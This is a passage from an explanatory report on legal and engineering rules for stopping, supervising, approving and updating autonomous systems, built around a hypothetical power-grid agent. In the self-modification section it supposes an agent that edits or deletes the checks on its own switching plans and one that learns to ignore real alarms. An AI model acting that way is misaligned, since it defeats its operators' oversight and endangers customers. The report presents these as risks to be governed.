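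One remedy is to make short sequences "atomic", which TS 8200 defines as guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. The agent's provider could treat connecting a replacement line and disconnecting the old one as a single operation, so that a stop command takes effect only before or after it. This guarantee is easier to give in software than in a substation, where a switch can jam.

Unlike the AI Act, TS 8200 also defines a safe state. The state must neither have nor lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and any uncertain state counts as unsafe. This is strict for learned systems, since ISO/IEC acknowledge that a system based on deep learning may always have states that nobody identified during development. An agent in such a state would count as unsafe even if every customer still had power. The definition is also hard to apply to electricity networks, because disconnecting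 a line usually has unwanted consequences for somebody. IEC 61508, which aims for tolerable risk, is easier to apply there.

### Stopping and supervising machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has much more detailed rules on stopping than the AI Act and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It does not cover high-voltage switchgear or transformers, so the network agent's provider can use it as a model but has no duty to follow it.

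Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and that control must override the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop. It must work at all times and in every operating mode, halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine. When machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous.

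Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any sooner. This is a clearer test than the AI Act's "as appropriate and proportionate". The Regulation also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Its ergonomic rules call for designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is what Uber required of its test driver in Tempe.

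The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck, to perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a remote command. It must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Separate rules limit what self-evolving machines may change about themselves.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to run when the function is inactive. The supervisor can use the function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. This narrow role is probably realistic because it does not require supervisors to steer a machine they have not been watching.

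These rules permit the supervisor's remote actions only when she can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. This condition is badly drafted because, read literally, it would bar her from stopping the machine remotely if a camera failed, just when she might need to. It makes sense for starting or moving the machine, and a manufacturer should probably apply it only to those actions, since the emergency stop must always be available.

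Machine makers may soon be able to use standards written for the AI Act as well. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, complying with those standards will count towards meeting the machinery requirements on high-risk AI until the machinery sector has its own standards. The draft standard on human oversight could therefore become relevant to robots if the Commission accepts it.

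### When stopping is dangerous

A warehouse truck is usually safe once it stops, but an aircraft in flight is safe only after it lands, which may take an hour. A monitor that only switched off a faulty flight controller would cause an accident, so a backup has to keep flying the aircraft until it lands. Engineers call such a system fail-operational.

A ventilator also has to keep working, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if it shuts down. If an AI system adjusts the breathing pattern to the patient, the backup could be a fixed pattern that a doctor has approved, combined with an alarm. The fixed pattern may suit the patient less well as her condition changes. It gives a nurse time to reach the bed, so safety still depends on staffing.

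In a power grid, stopping can mean disconnecting a line or freezing all switches in place, and neither keeps the network safe indefinitely. Disconnecting a line protects it but shifts its load to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Freezing the switches avoids this at first but becomes less safe as demand changes.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose dividing the work by speed and consequence. They would leave stabilisation within milliseconds entirely to automatic systems, provided the design ensures safety, because people cannot react that fast. For restoring service and reconfiguring the network, they want a person to approve high-consequence actions beforehand. The proposal is conceptual and they do not test it, but it fits the network agent well, because the agent's work is mostly reconfiguration, which can usually wait a few minutes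 for the engineer.

A monitor could make that work safer by checking whether the agent can safely stop after each step. Grid operators commonly plan their networks so that the loss of any one line or transformer does not overload the rest, a principle known as N−1. Before each step, conventional software could calculate whether the network would still meet this condition if the agent stopped right after it, and block the step if it would not. The engineer could then press the stop button after any step without setting off a chain of failures.

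This check covers only the electrical limits. The monitor would accept a plan that cuts off a street where somebody depends on a ventilator at home, as long as every remaining line stays within its rating. To prevent that, the operator has to either give the monitor a list of customers the agent must never disconnect and keep it up to date, or require the engineer's approval before the agent disconnects anyone.

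## Operation with nobody in continuous control

If the network operator requires approval before its agent disconnects anyone, an engineer must be available all night to answer requests. Road vehicle regulators go further and allow a car to drive while nobody watches the road. In return, they require the manufacturer to demonstrate much more about the car before sale and to keep checking its performance afterwards.

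### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules on automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the rules as covering systems that can perform the entire task of driving within a stated operating domain, such as motorways in dry weather. Some of these systems never need a fallback user, while others need one who does not have to watch the road but must take over when the system signals.

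The rules do not cover driver assistance, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The European Transport Safety Council's *Briefing* warns that a car that steers and overtakes may seem nearly the same to its driver whether the driver or the system is responsible.

The World Forum adopted the rules in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries such as Japan and the EU members, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26, for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, is only a template. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country that cannot incorporate the template need only tell the World Forum why. The law firm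 Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. China has its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. Even then, it will not automatically allow driverless cars on public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. The EU already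 has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Cars fall under Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The UN rules require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". For example, if the case claimed that the car gives way to pedestrians at night in the rain, the manufacturer would have to explain why its sensors and software make this likely and support the explanation with test results.

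The rules contain few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Sidley quotes some of the performance requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The text attaches no numbers to these requirements.

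The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, because a safety case is only as reliable as the company that writes it. The system is the set of procedures the manufacturer uses to find and control risks from development until the last car leaves the road. Sidley reports that it includes regular internal and external audits. Sandhu and colleagues add that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case.

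Road tests alone can't show that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Suppose such drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving 300 miles a day would take more than 27 years to cover that distance.

The manufacturer therefore has to combine road tests with simulation and tests on a closed track. It must show that its simulations are credible, which includes knowing where they stop resembling real traffic. The authority can run or request further tests to confirm the results. The European Commission suggested in a proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that these tests might take place inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it. Tests at the boundary seem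 especially valuable, because a car that drives well in light rain still has to detect when the rain becomes too heavy.

The Commission also proposed that user tests include the range of people likely to use the car, not only engineers. This would avoid a weakness of many oversight trials, whose participants know the system better than its eventual users do.

The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving, so the car on sale should behave like the car in the tests. A safety case is still harder to make when a single AI model handles everything from perception to steering. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider specific requirements for such "end-to-end" systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An assessor faces the same problem before any accident, because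 the manufacturer can show that the car usually behaves well but may not be able to explain why.

### Handing over and stopping

When a driving system has a fault or reaches the edge of its operating domain, it must hand over to a person or stop by itself. A system with a fallback user normally prompts the user to take over, and it must determine whether the user is "suitably engaged" before handing over control. The adopted text bases this partly on whether the user touches the steering wheel and looks at an area relevant to driving. The working group accepted an explanation that these areas include the mirrors and the instrument display and that, depending on the situation, looking at one of them is enough.

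A user could meet both conditions without understanding the traffic around her. The Uber operator in Tempe looked up too late to work out what was happening. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter conditions, under which the user would have to show an appropriate response to the handover. The car would switch off any entertainment it had allowed, release control gradually and take it back if she drove unsafely. If she was still not ready when time ran out, the car would stop.

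That final state is the road vehicle's version of a safe state. SAE, the engineering association whose levels of driving automation most regulators use, calls it the "minimal risk condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised that term as ambiguous and described an earlier proposal for a hierarchy of such conditions, depending on the circumstances. The UN rules use "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk of driving with a broken sensor but creates the risk that a lorry will hit the car from behind.

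The reporting rules do not deal well with this problem. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach its mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft also did not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stopped on a level crossing would have reached its mitigated risk condition, and its manufacturer might have nothing to report unless something else went wrong. China's standard at least requires cars with a fallback user to be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, which should help them reach the hard shoulder.

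Somebody also has to decide what happens after a stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats returning the vehicle to normal operation, or to a workshop, as a separate problem and examines how far technology can replace human intervention in it. In a paper from September 2026, the United Kingdom listed the duties that follow such a stop among the questions the UN rules leave open. The network agent's provider faces the same question, because an automatic shutdown at night may leave the network safe for only an hour, and somebody has to be available within that time.

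### Help from a distance

Most driverless services still have people in an office who can help a car. Another British paper distinguishes four things they might do:

- Remote termination disables the driving system until somebody lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management consists of observing the cars without driving them.
- Remote assistance provides information while the system continues to drive.
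- Remote driving puts the distant person in charge of the steering and brakes.

According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN rules require every vehicle to support remote termination and to prevent reactivation until it is authorised again. This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not require a stop control to work remotely or to remain engaged.

In May 2026, however, the working group listed remote assistance among the topics missing from the first version. The omission matters because driverless services may depend on remote assistance when their software can't resolve a situation. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* gives examples from SAE's definitions, such as interpreting the hand signals of a person directing traffic. The assistant doesn't drive the car in this case, but her mistake could still send it into oncoming traffic.

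Assistance can also fail because too many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis encountered dark traffic lights. Waymo said the cars' requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays contributed to congestion. Suppose 300 cars request help within ten minutes, each request takes 30 seconds and ten assistants are on duty. The assistants can answer 200 requests in that time, leaving 100 cars waiting in the road. The British paper suggests that the UN rules might in future specify how a system must perform when expected help does not arrive. Such a requirement would be at least as useful for the network agent, since a storm that causes many faults would also lead to many requests to the same engineer.

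Some national rules are more specific about the people involved. In France, remote operators need an authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle, and a separate supervisor checks that they follow the procedures, according to the transport directorate DGITM (2024). The American regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance.

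### Watching the cars after approval

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report to the authorities. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operating domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications as reportable events. The manufacturer has to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. A recorder in each car stores what the system did. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final changes made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after.

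According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the main purpose of monitoring is to detect early when an automated driving system no longer responds as it did in its assessment, for instance after a software update. Accidents would reveal this late, so researchers look for measurements that change beforehand. The European Commission presented one attempt in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer whose cars start following other vehicles more closely could therefore investigate before anyone is hurt.

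Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports the reporting duties but wants them to also cover the number of miles driven and whether a remote assistant was involved. The request for miles is clearly justified. A company with 6 crashes in 3 million miles has fewer crashes than one with 10 in 20 million miles, but four times the crash rate. A record of remote assistance matters for a similar reason, since a fleet may look safe only because people keep intervening.

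### Are the UN rules only a start?

Consumer Reports also considers the comparison with a careful human driver insufficient unless regulators have objective criteria for measuring it. Without such criteria, a manufacturer could choose the comparison that suits it best. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case would become a documentation exercise, and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car is safe enough.

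The second danger is greater in the United States than in Europe. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after sale, whereas Regulation 185 requires an authority to review the safety case before approval. But an authority can only review well if it knows what to check. In September 2026, the United Kingdom found that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. GlobalAutoRegs lists an official guidance document among the papers for the World Forum's November session. The document may help with interpretation, but according to a draft from May, such guidance would create no new obligations.

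Defenders of safety cases can reply that fixed tests would be worse, because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass twenty known scenarios and the list would be out of date within a few years. To make a safety case, the company must look for the dangers of its own design, including those that no regulator has thought of. This is a good argument for safety cases but a weak one against adding some minimum tests, since a car that fails to stop for a child in a track test should not be approved, however persuasive its safety case is.

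The governments that wrote the rules regard them as unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative welcomed the drafts but said more needed to be done, and described more detailed national provisions. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments under its new mandate.

### Who answers when no one drives

The UN rules set safety requirements for the car but leave each country to decide who is liable or commits an offence when the car breaks the law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has one of the most complete sets of rules on this question. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that a person be able to oversee the system.

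The Act then divides the driver's responsibilities among three parties. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If someone must be able to take over the driving, that person is the "user-in-charge". She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she loses this immunity when the handover period ends. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

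This arrangement avoids much of the unfairness that Green sees in oversight policies, because the law does not hold a person responsible for failing to watch something she was told she need not watch. It would not have protected the Uber operator in Tempe, whose job was to monitor the car and intervene. A company that obtains authorisation to operate without supervision has to accept responsibility itself, but one that keeps a person at the wheel to supervise can still leave her with the blame.

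The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify information relevant to safety. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. Companies have most of the evidence about their own software, and both provisions address this.

The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales had consulted on this standard and two others: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through her own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low, and the Commission also recorded the view that any standard must be measurable. A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, but statistics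 describe only the average. In June 2025, the government announced that it intended to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Aircraft, ships and weapons

Aviation regulators have been more reluctant to do without a person who is paying attention. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI by how much authority people retain. At level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, "human–AI teaming", the system either decides and acts under a person's direction (2A) or shares tasks with a person who has only partial authority (2B). At level 3, the person intervenes only when the system alerts them (3A) or has no part in the operation (3B).

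In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and took comments until February 2026. They cover levels 1 and 2, but not operation without human supervision. A 2025 study for EASA suggests why the agency is cautious. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that flying an airliner with one pilot at the controls while the other rested was as safe as flying with two. The difficulties it considered included fatigue and the sudden incapacity of the pilot on duty.

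The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) committees have agreed that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The draft code also requires limits on the conditions in which the ship may operate and a fallback state for when it can't stay within them. Under the timetable set in 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026, and a mandatory one is to enter into force in January 2032. This gives flag states time to gather experience before the rules become mandatory, which seems wise given how few such ships exist.

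Weapons fall outside the AI Act but provide a contrast. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not mean that anyone must be able to intervene after launch. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the target area, the time and the type of target, and then release a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further contact.

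To support this judgment, the directive requires the weapon to complete its attack within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to end the attack or seek further input. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. One practical reason for this approach is that an enemy can jam the radio link needed to intervene. But the directive does not define "appropriate", so the officials who want a weapon have considerable freedom to decide how much judgment it needs. Judgment exercised beforehand also helps little if a school bus enters the target area a minute after launch. The network engineer who sets limits in the evening faces the same problem if a hospital switches to its last supply line at midnight.

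### Withdrawing the person in stages

A regulator could also remove the attentive person gradually. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and oversight by a physician loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
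2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Fixed numbers are easy to enforce, but they do not measure safety. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one. If the physician finds no errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error does, which could range from causing a rash to harming an unborn child.

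The evidence for leaving the first stage would be stronger if the state set an error limit in advance. For at least some patients, the physician should also choose a treatment before she sees the system's choice, because otherwise her agreement may reflect automation bias. The first 100 patients may include few with rare complications, so the company should add simulated patients who, for example, are pregnant or take a conflicting medicine.

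Before the second stage ends, the physician needs to know how patients fared. Side effects can take weeks to appear, but a popular service might reach its 500th patient within days. The trigger should therefore include a minimum follow-up period as well as a number of patients. Reviewing decisions afterwards works reasonably well for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one before it does lasting harm, but it would be much less suitable for an injection.

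The usefulness of the last stage depends on the sample size. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and 10 are seriously wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A 90% chance would require just over 200. The state should also decide what sends the pilot back to an earlier stage. A serious error obviously should, but so should a change in the software or a new group of patients, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

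The network operator could adopt similar stages, beginning with approval of each switching plan. It would need separate counts for different conditions, since 500 correct plans on mild spring days are very little evidence of how the agent would behave in a winter storm.

### What would carry over to a general-purpose agent

The table compares the arrangements for road vehicles, aircraft, ships and weapons. The aviation row refers to levels 1 and 2, at which a person is still involved.

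| System | Responsibility | Limits | Response to failure | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car under the UN rules | Manufacturer, for the safety case and monitoring; national law decides liability | Stated roads, weather and speeds | Fallback user takes over, or the car stops | Critical events promptly, some follow-ups within 30 days, data every year |
| British car with no user-in-charge | Authorised company for the driving, licensed operator for the journey | Terms of the authorisation and licence | Car deals with the problem; operator detects it and responds | Safety information to the regulator |
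| AI in an aircraft | Crew and airline | Approved conditions of use | Crew takes over | Safety incidents, under general aviation law |
| Autonomous cargo ship | Human master, on board or ashore | Defined operating conditions | Fallback state; master intervenes | Casualties, under general maritime law |
| US autonomous weapon | Commander and operators | Target, time and area | Weapon ends the attack or seeks input | Approvals and deployments, annually to Congress |

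Several of these duties could apply to almost any agent, because they do not depend on knowing in advance what task it will perform. A law could name a company that answers for the agent's actions and require that company to run an audited safety management system, keep records and report incidents. The law could also require a remote stop that stays in force until an authorised person lifts it.

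The safety case carries over less easily, because for driving it relies on a comparison with people who do the same job. Millions of people drive, and their crashes per mile are on record. No such record exists for a job that combines switching a network, writing software and negotiating with suppliers. Counting actions instead of miles wouldn't work well either, since reading a measurement and disconnecting a hospital would each count as one action.

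The fallback also depends on the task. For an automated vehicle, stopping at the roadside is a reasonable response to a broken sensor, heavy snow or a confused passenger, so engineers can develop and test one manoeuvre for many kinds of failure. An agent with several unrelated jobs needs a different safe state for each. After a single stop command, it may have to finish a switching sequence, undo a half-completed payment and leave a software installation as it is.

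The operating domain is probably the hardest feature to transfer. A car can use a map and a rain sensor to check whether it is still within its domain, and the manufacturer must report when it drives outside. A general-purpose agent would need to recognise when a plain-language request falls outside the kinds of work it was assessed for, even though its vendor sells it for its ability to take on new work. The network agent's provider can avoid the problem by approving it for named substations, a fixed list of switching operations and a range of weather and loads. The agent could then operate overnight on terms similar to a driverless car's, provided its software refuses everything else.

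## Learning and self-modification after approval

An approval for named substations and a fixed list of switching operations protects people only while the agent remains the same, in the respects that matter, as when it was assessed. A lift changes mainly through wear, which inspectors know where to look for, but the network agent can change in at least five ways without any wear.

| Kind of change | Example from the network | Who or what makes it |
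|---|---|---|
| Maker's update | The vendor installs a newer language model | The vendor |
| Continual learning | A load-forecasting model retrains every night on the day's measurements | Software, on the vendor's schedule |
| Accumulated memory | The agent notes that a certain alarm is usually false and begins to discount it | The agent |
| New tools or permissions | The operator lets the agent change more relay settings | The operator |
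| Self-rewriting | The agent edits the script that checks its switching plans | The agent |

These five kinds of change leave different traces. A vendor's update normally has a version number and a date. Continual learning alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so comparing two copies shows that the model has changed but not what the agent will now do differently. Accumulated memory does not change the weights, so an inspector who checked only that the model file was still the approved one would find nothing wrong, even if the agent had started to ignore a genuine alarm. A new permission extends what the agent can do without affecting how it decides. Self-rewriting is the hardest to deal with because the agent may alter the check that would have revealed the other changes.

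### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same customer. Under Article 25, anyone other than the provider who makes such a modification becomes the provider.

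The word "affects" leaves much room for interpretation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept of substantial modification to the "Blue Guide", the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial roughly when it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. A software update can count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

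Schnurr applies the concept of substantial modification to software that ranks job applicants. If the employer also uses the software to decide on promotions and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, this is probably a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered it. It is much less clear whether the concept applies if the employer retrains the software on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, or if the vendor installs a newer language model. Lowering the cut-off may raise the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. An engineer could make a similar change to the network agent by raising the load that it may switch without approval.

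Nannini and colleagues treat some adaptation by agents as normal operation. An agent may choose among documented tools, look up documents and learn within a session without being substantially modified, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and assessed this behaviour. They think unplanned learning that changes the weights may count as a substantial modification. They find it hardest to classify memory that persists between sessions and gradually changes what the agent does, and combinations of tools that nobody anticipated. New permissions are usually easier to classify. An operator that gives the agent access to relays which the assessment excluded has clearly raised the risk, and would probably become the provider.

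Article 3(23) does not require that a person make the change, so the agent's own edits can be substantial modifications. But Article 25 assigns the resulting duties to whoever "makes" the modification, and an agent cannot hold legal duties. If an engineer tells the agent to be less cautious during a storm and it responds by deleting a check from its own code, the vendor could blame her instruction, and the operator could blame a design that allowed the deletion. Schnurr sees a similar difficulty when an agent drifts into a high-risk use that nobody chose, because the Act's rule on changed purposes presupposes a deliberate decision.

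The provider can avoid most of this trouble by letting the agent propose changes to its code but not install them. A person would then decide whether each proposal needs a new assessment. The operator would have to wait longer for improvements, but the agent could no longer make a substantial modification and act on it before anyone had reviewed it.

In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they include general criteria, a typology of technical and organisational changes, and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. His typology includes changes to human oversight. On that view, an operator that cut the night shift from two engineers to one could alter the agent's risk as much as a software update would.

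### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A planned manual update is probably exempt too, because Article 3(23) excludes from substantial modifications any change that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment.

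As Schnurr points out, this lets the provider choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider might write that its agent "may adapt its behaviour to improve efficiency" and later argue that it had foreseen every change. That argument should fail, because nobody can assess a change without knowing its limits. But the network agent's provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so an authority might not read that wording until after an accident.

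In the United States, an outside body, the FDA, reviews the plan first. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for medical devices that use AI. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a manufacturer with an accepted plan can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* adds that a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that anything outside it still needs the agency's review. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the same three components in an earlier version of the guidance.

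| Component of an FDA plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make | Description of predetermined changes in the technical documentation |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and install each change, and what result counts as a pass | Technical solutions that keep the system compliant, with no set format |
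| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | The general risk-management duty in Article 9 |

The American plan is stricter about method. A manufacturer that wants to retrain a model has to specify in advance where the new data will come from and what the new version must achieve. The FDA also expects the impact assessment to consider the combined effect of all planned changes, which Article 43(4) does not mention.

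European medical law has its own rules on changes to a certified device, and these could require fresh approval for a predetermined change that Article 43(4) exempts. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* reports that two EU advisory groups recommend reading those rules so that such a change needs no fresh approval. But the firm also notes that notified bodies, the outside assessors, tend to be strict, partly because they fear liability. An assessor may therefore still want to examine a change that the guidance exempts.

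Aviation is the most cautious of these sectors. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes learning in operation. A manufacturer can still improve a model, but it must train the new version on the ground and get the change approved before installing it. This makes the approved software easy to identify, but its performance can still get worse as the traffic, weather and sensors around it change.

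### Small steps that add up

A plan with numeric limits can still fail if the limits apply only to each update separately. Suppose a regulator approves software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The software found 95% of bleeds in the vendor's tests, and the approval requires it to find at least 92%. Under the accepted plan, the vendor may retrain it every three months, as long as the new version's detection rate is no more than 1 percentage point below the previous version's.

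| Version | Bleeds found | Change from the previous version | Passes the plan's test | Meets the approved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | | | Yes |
| First retraining | 94.2% | −0.8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second retraining | 93.4% | −0.8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Third retraining | 92.6% | −0.8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth retraining | 91.8% | −0.8 points | Yes | No |

After a year, the software misses 82 of every 1,000 patients with a bleed instead of 50, although the vendor has followed the plan's test every time. A reviewer could have found this gap in the plan with simple arithmetic, because four retrainings could lower sensitivity by up to 4 points, and it could fall only 3 points before reaching the 92% minimum. The plan should compare each version with both the original and its predecessor, and should reject any version below 92%.

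The fourth retraining probably falls outside Article 43(4), which exempts changes to the system "and its performance" only if they were predetermined. Schnurr likewise holds that exempt changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. If so, the vendor would have broken the law even though it passed its own test.

In practice, sampling error would make the decline harder to detect. With 400 bleeding scans in the test set, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so a drop of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 7,300 such scans. The vendor needs fewer if it runs both versions on the same scans, because only the scans on which they disagree affect the comparison.

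An average can also hide a decline among some patients. If detection falls from 95% to 85% in the tenth of patients who are under 40 but rises to 95.6% in everyone else, the overall rate drops by less than half a point and the version passes. The plan therefore needs separate limits for the groups that matter medically, and enough scans from each group to check them.

A feedback loop could cause such a decline. Suppose the software misses a faint bleed and the radiologist, who relies on it, records the scan as normal. The next retraining uses that wrong label, so the software becomes a little more likely to miss faint bleeds. If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its developer to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The vendor could comply by paying specialists to label a random sample of scans without seeing the software's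 answer.

It is uncertain whether Article 15(4) also covers an agent's memory, because the article applies to systems that "continue to learn" and the Act does not define learning. Memory poses the same danger, because an agent that discounts an alarm stops investigating it and so never discovers that the alarm was correct.

### Monitoring, incidents and older systems

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan, to evaluate whether the system still complies. Before July 2026, the Act required the Commission to set the plan's contents in a binding act. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition, the Commission now only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but will make it harder for an authority to object to a plan that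 measures the wrong things.

Where relevant, monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems. Schnurr illustrates why with a hospital that links several systems from different vendors. One system gives each patient a risk score before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk model on newer data, as its declared plan allows, which makes the model more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system's vendor tested its alarms with the old scores. If some patients now receive lower scores, their alarms may sound later, although nobody has changed the ward system.

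Considered separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The first vendor would detect the problem only if it monitored how other systems use its scores, and it may not know which systems receive them. The hospital is better placed to notice the problem, but under the Act it is normally just a deployer. The most practical solution is probably contracts under which vendors warn the hospital before each update and the hospital tests the whole chain.

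If monitoring fails and someone suffers serious harm, the provider must report it under Article 73. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many power cuts. If the agent blacks out a district for three hours, nobody is hurt, and the operator restores power by closing the switches again, the disruption has been reversed. The provider may then have nothing to report unless there was serious damage to property.

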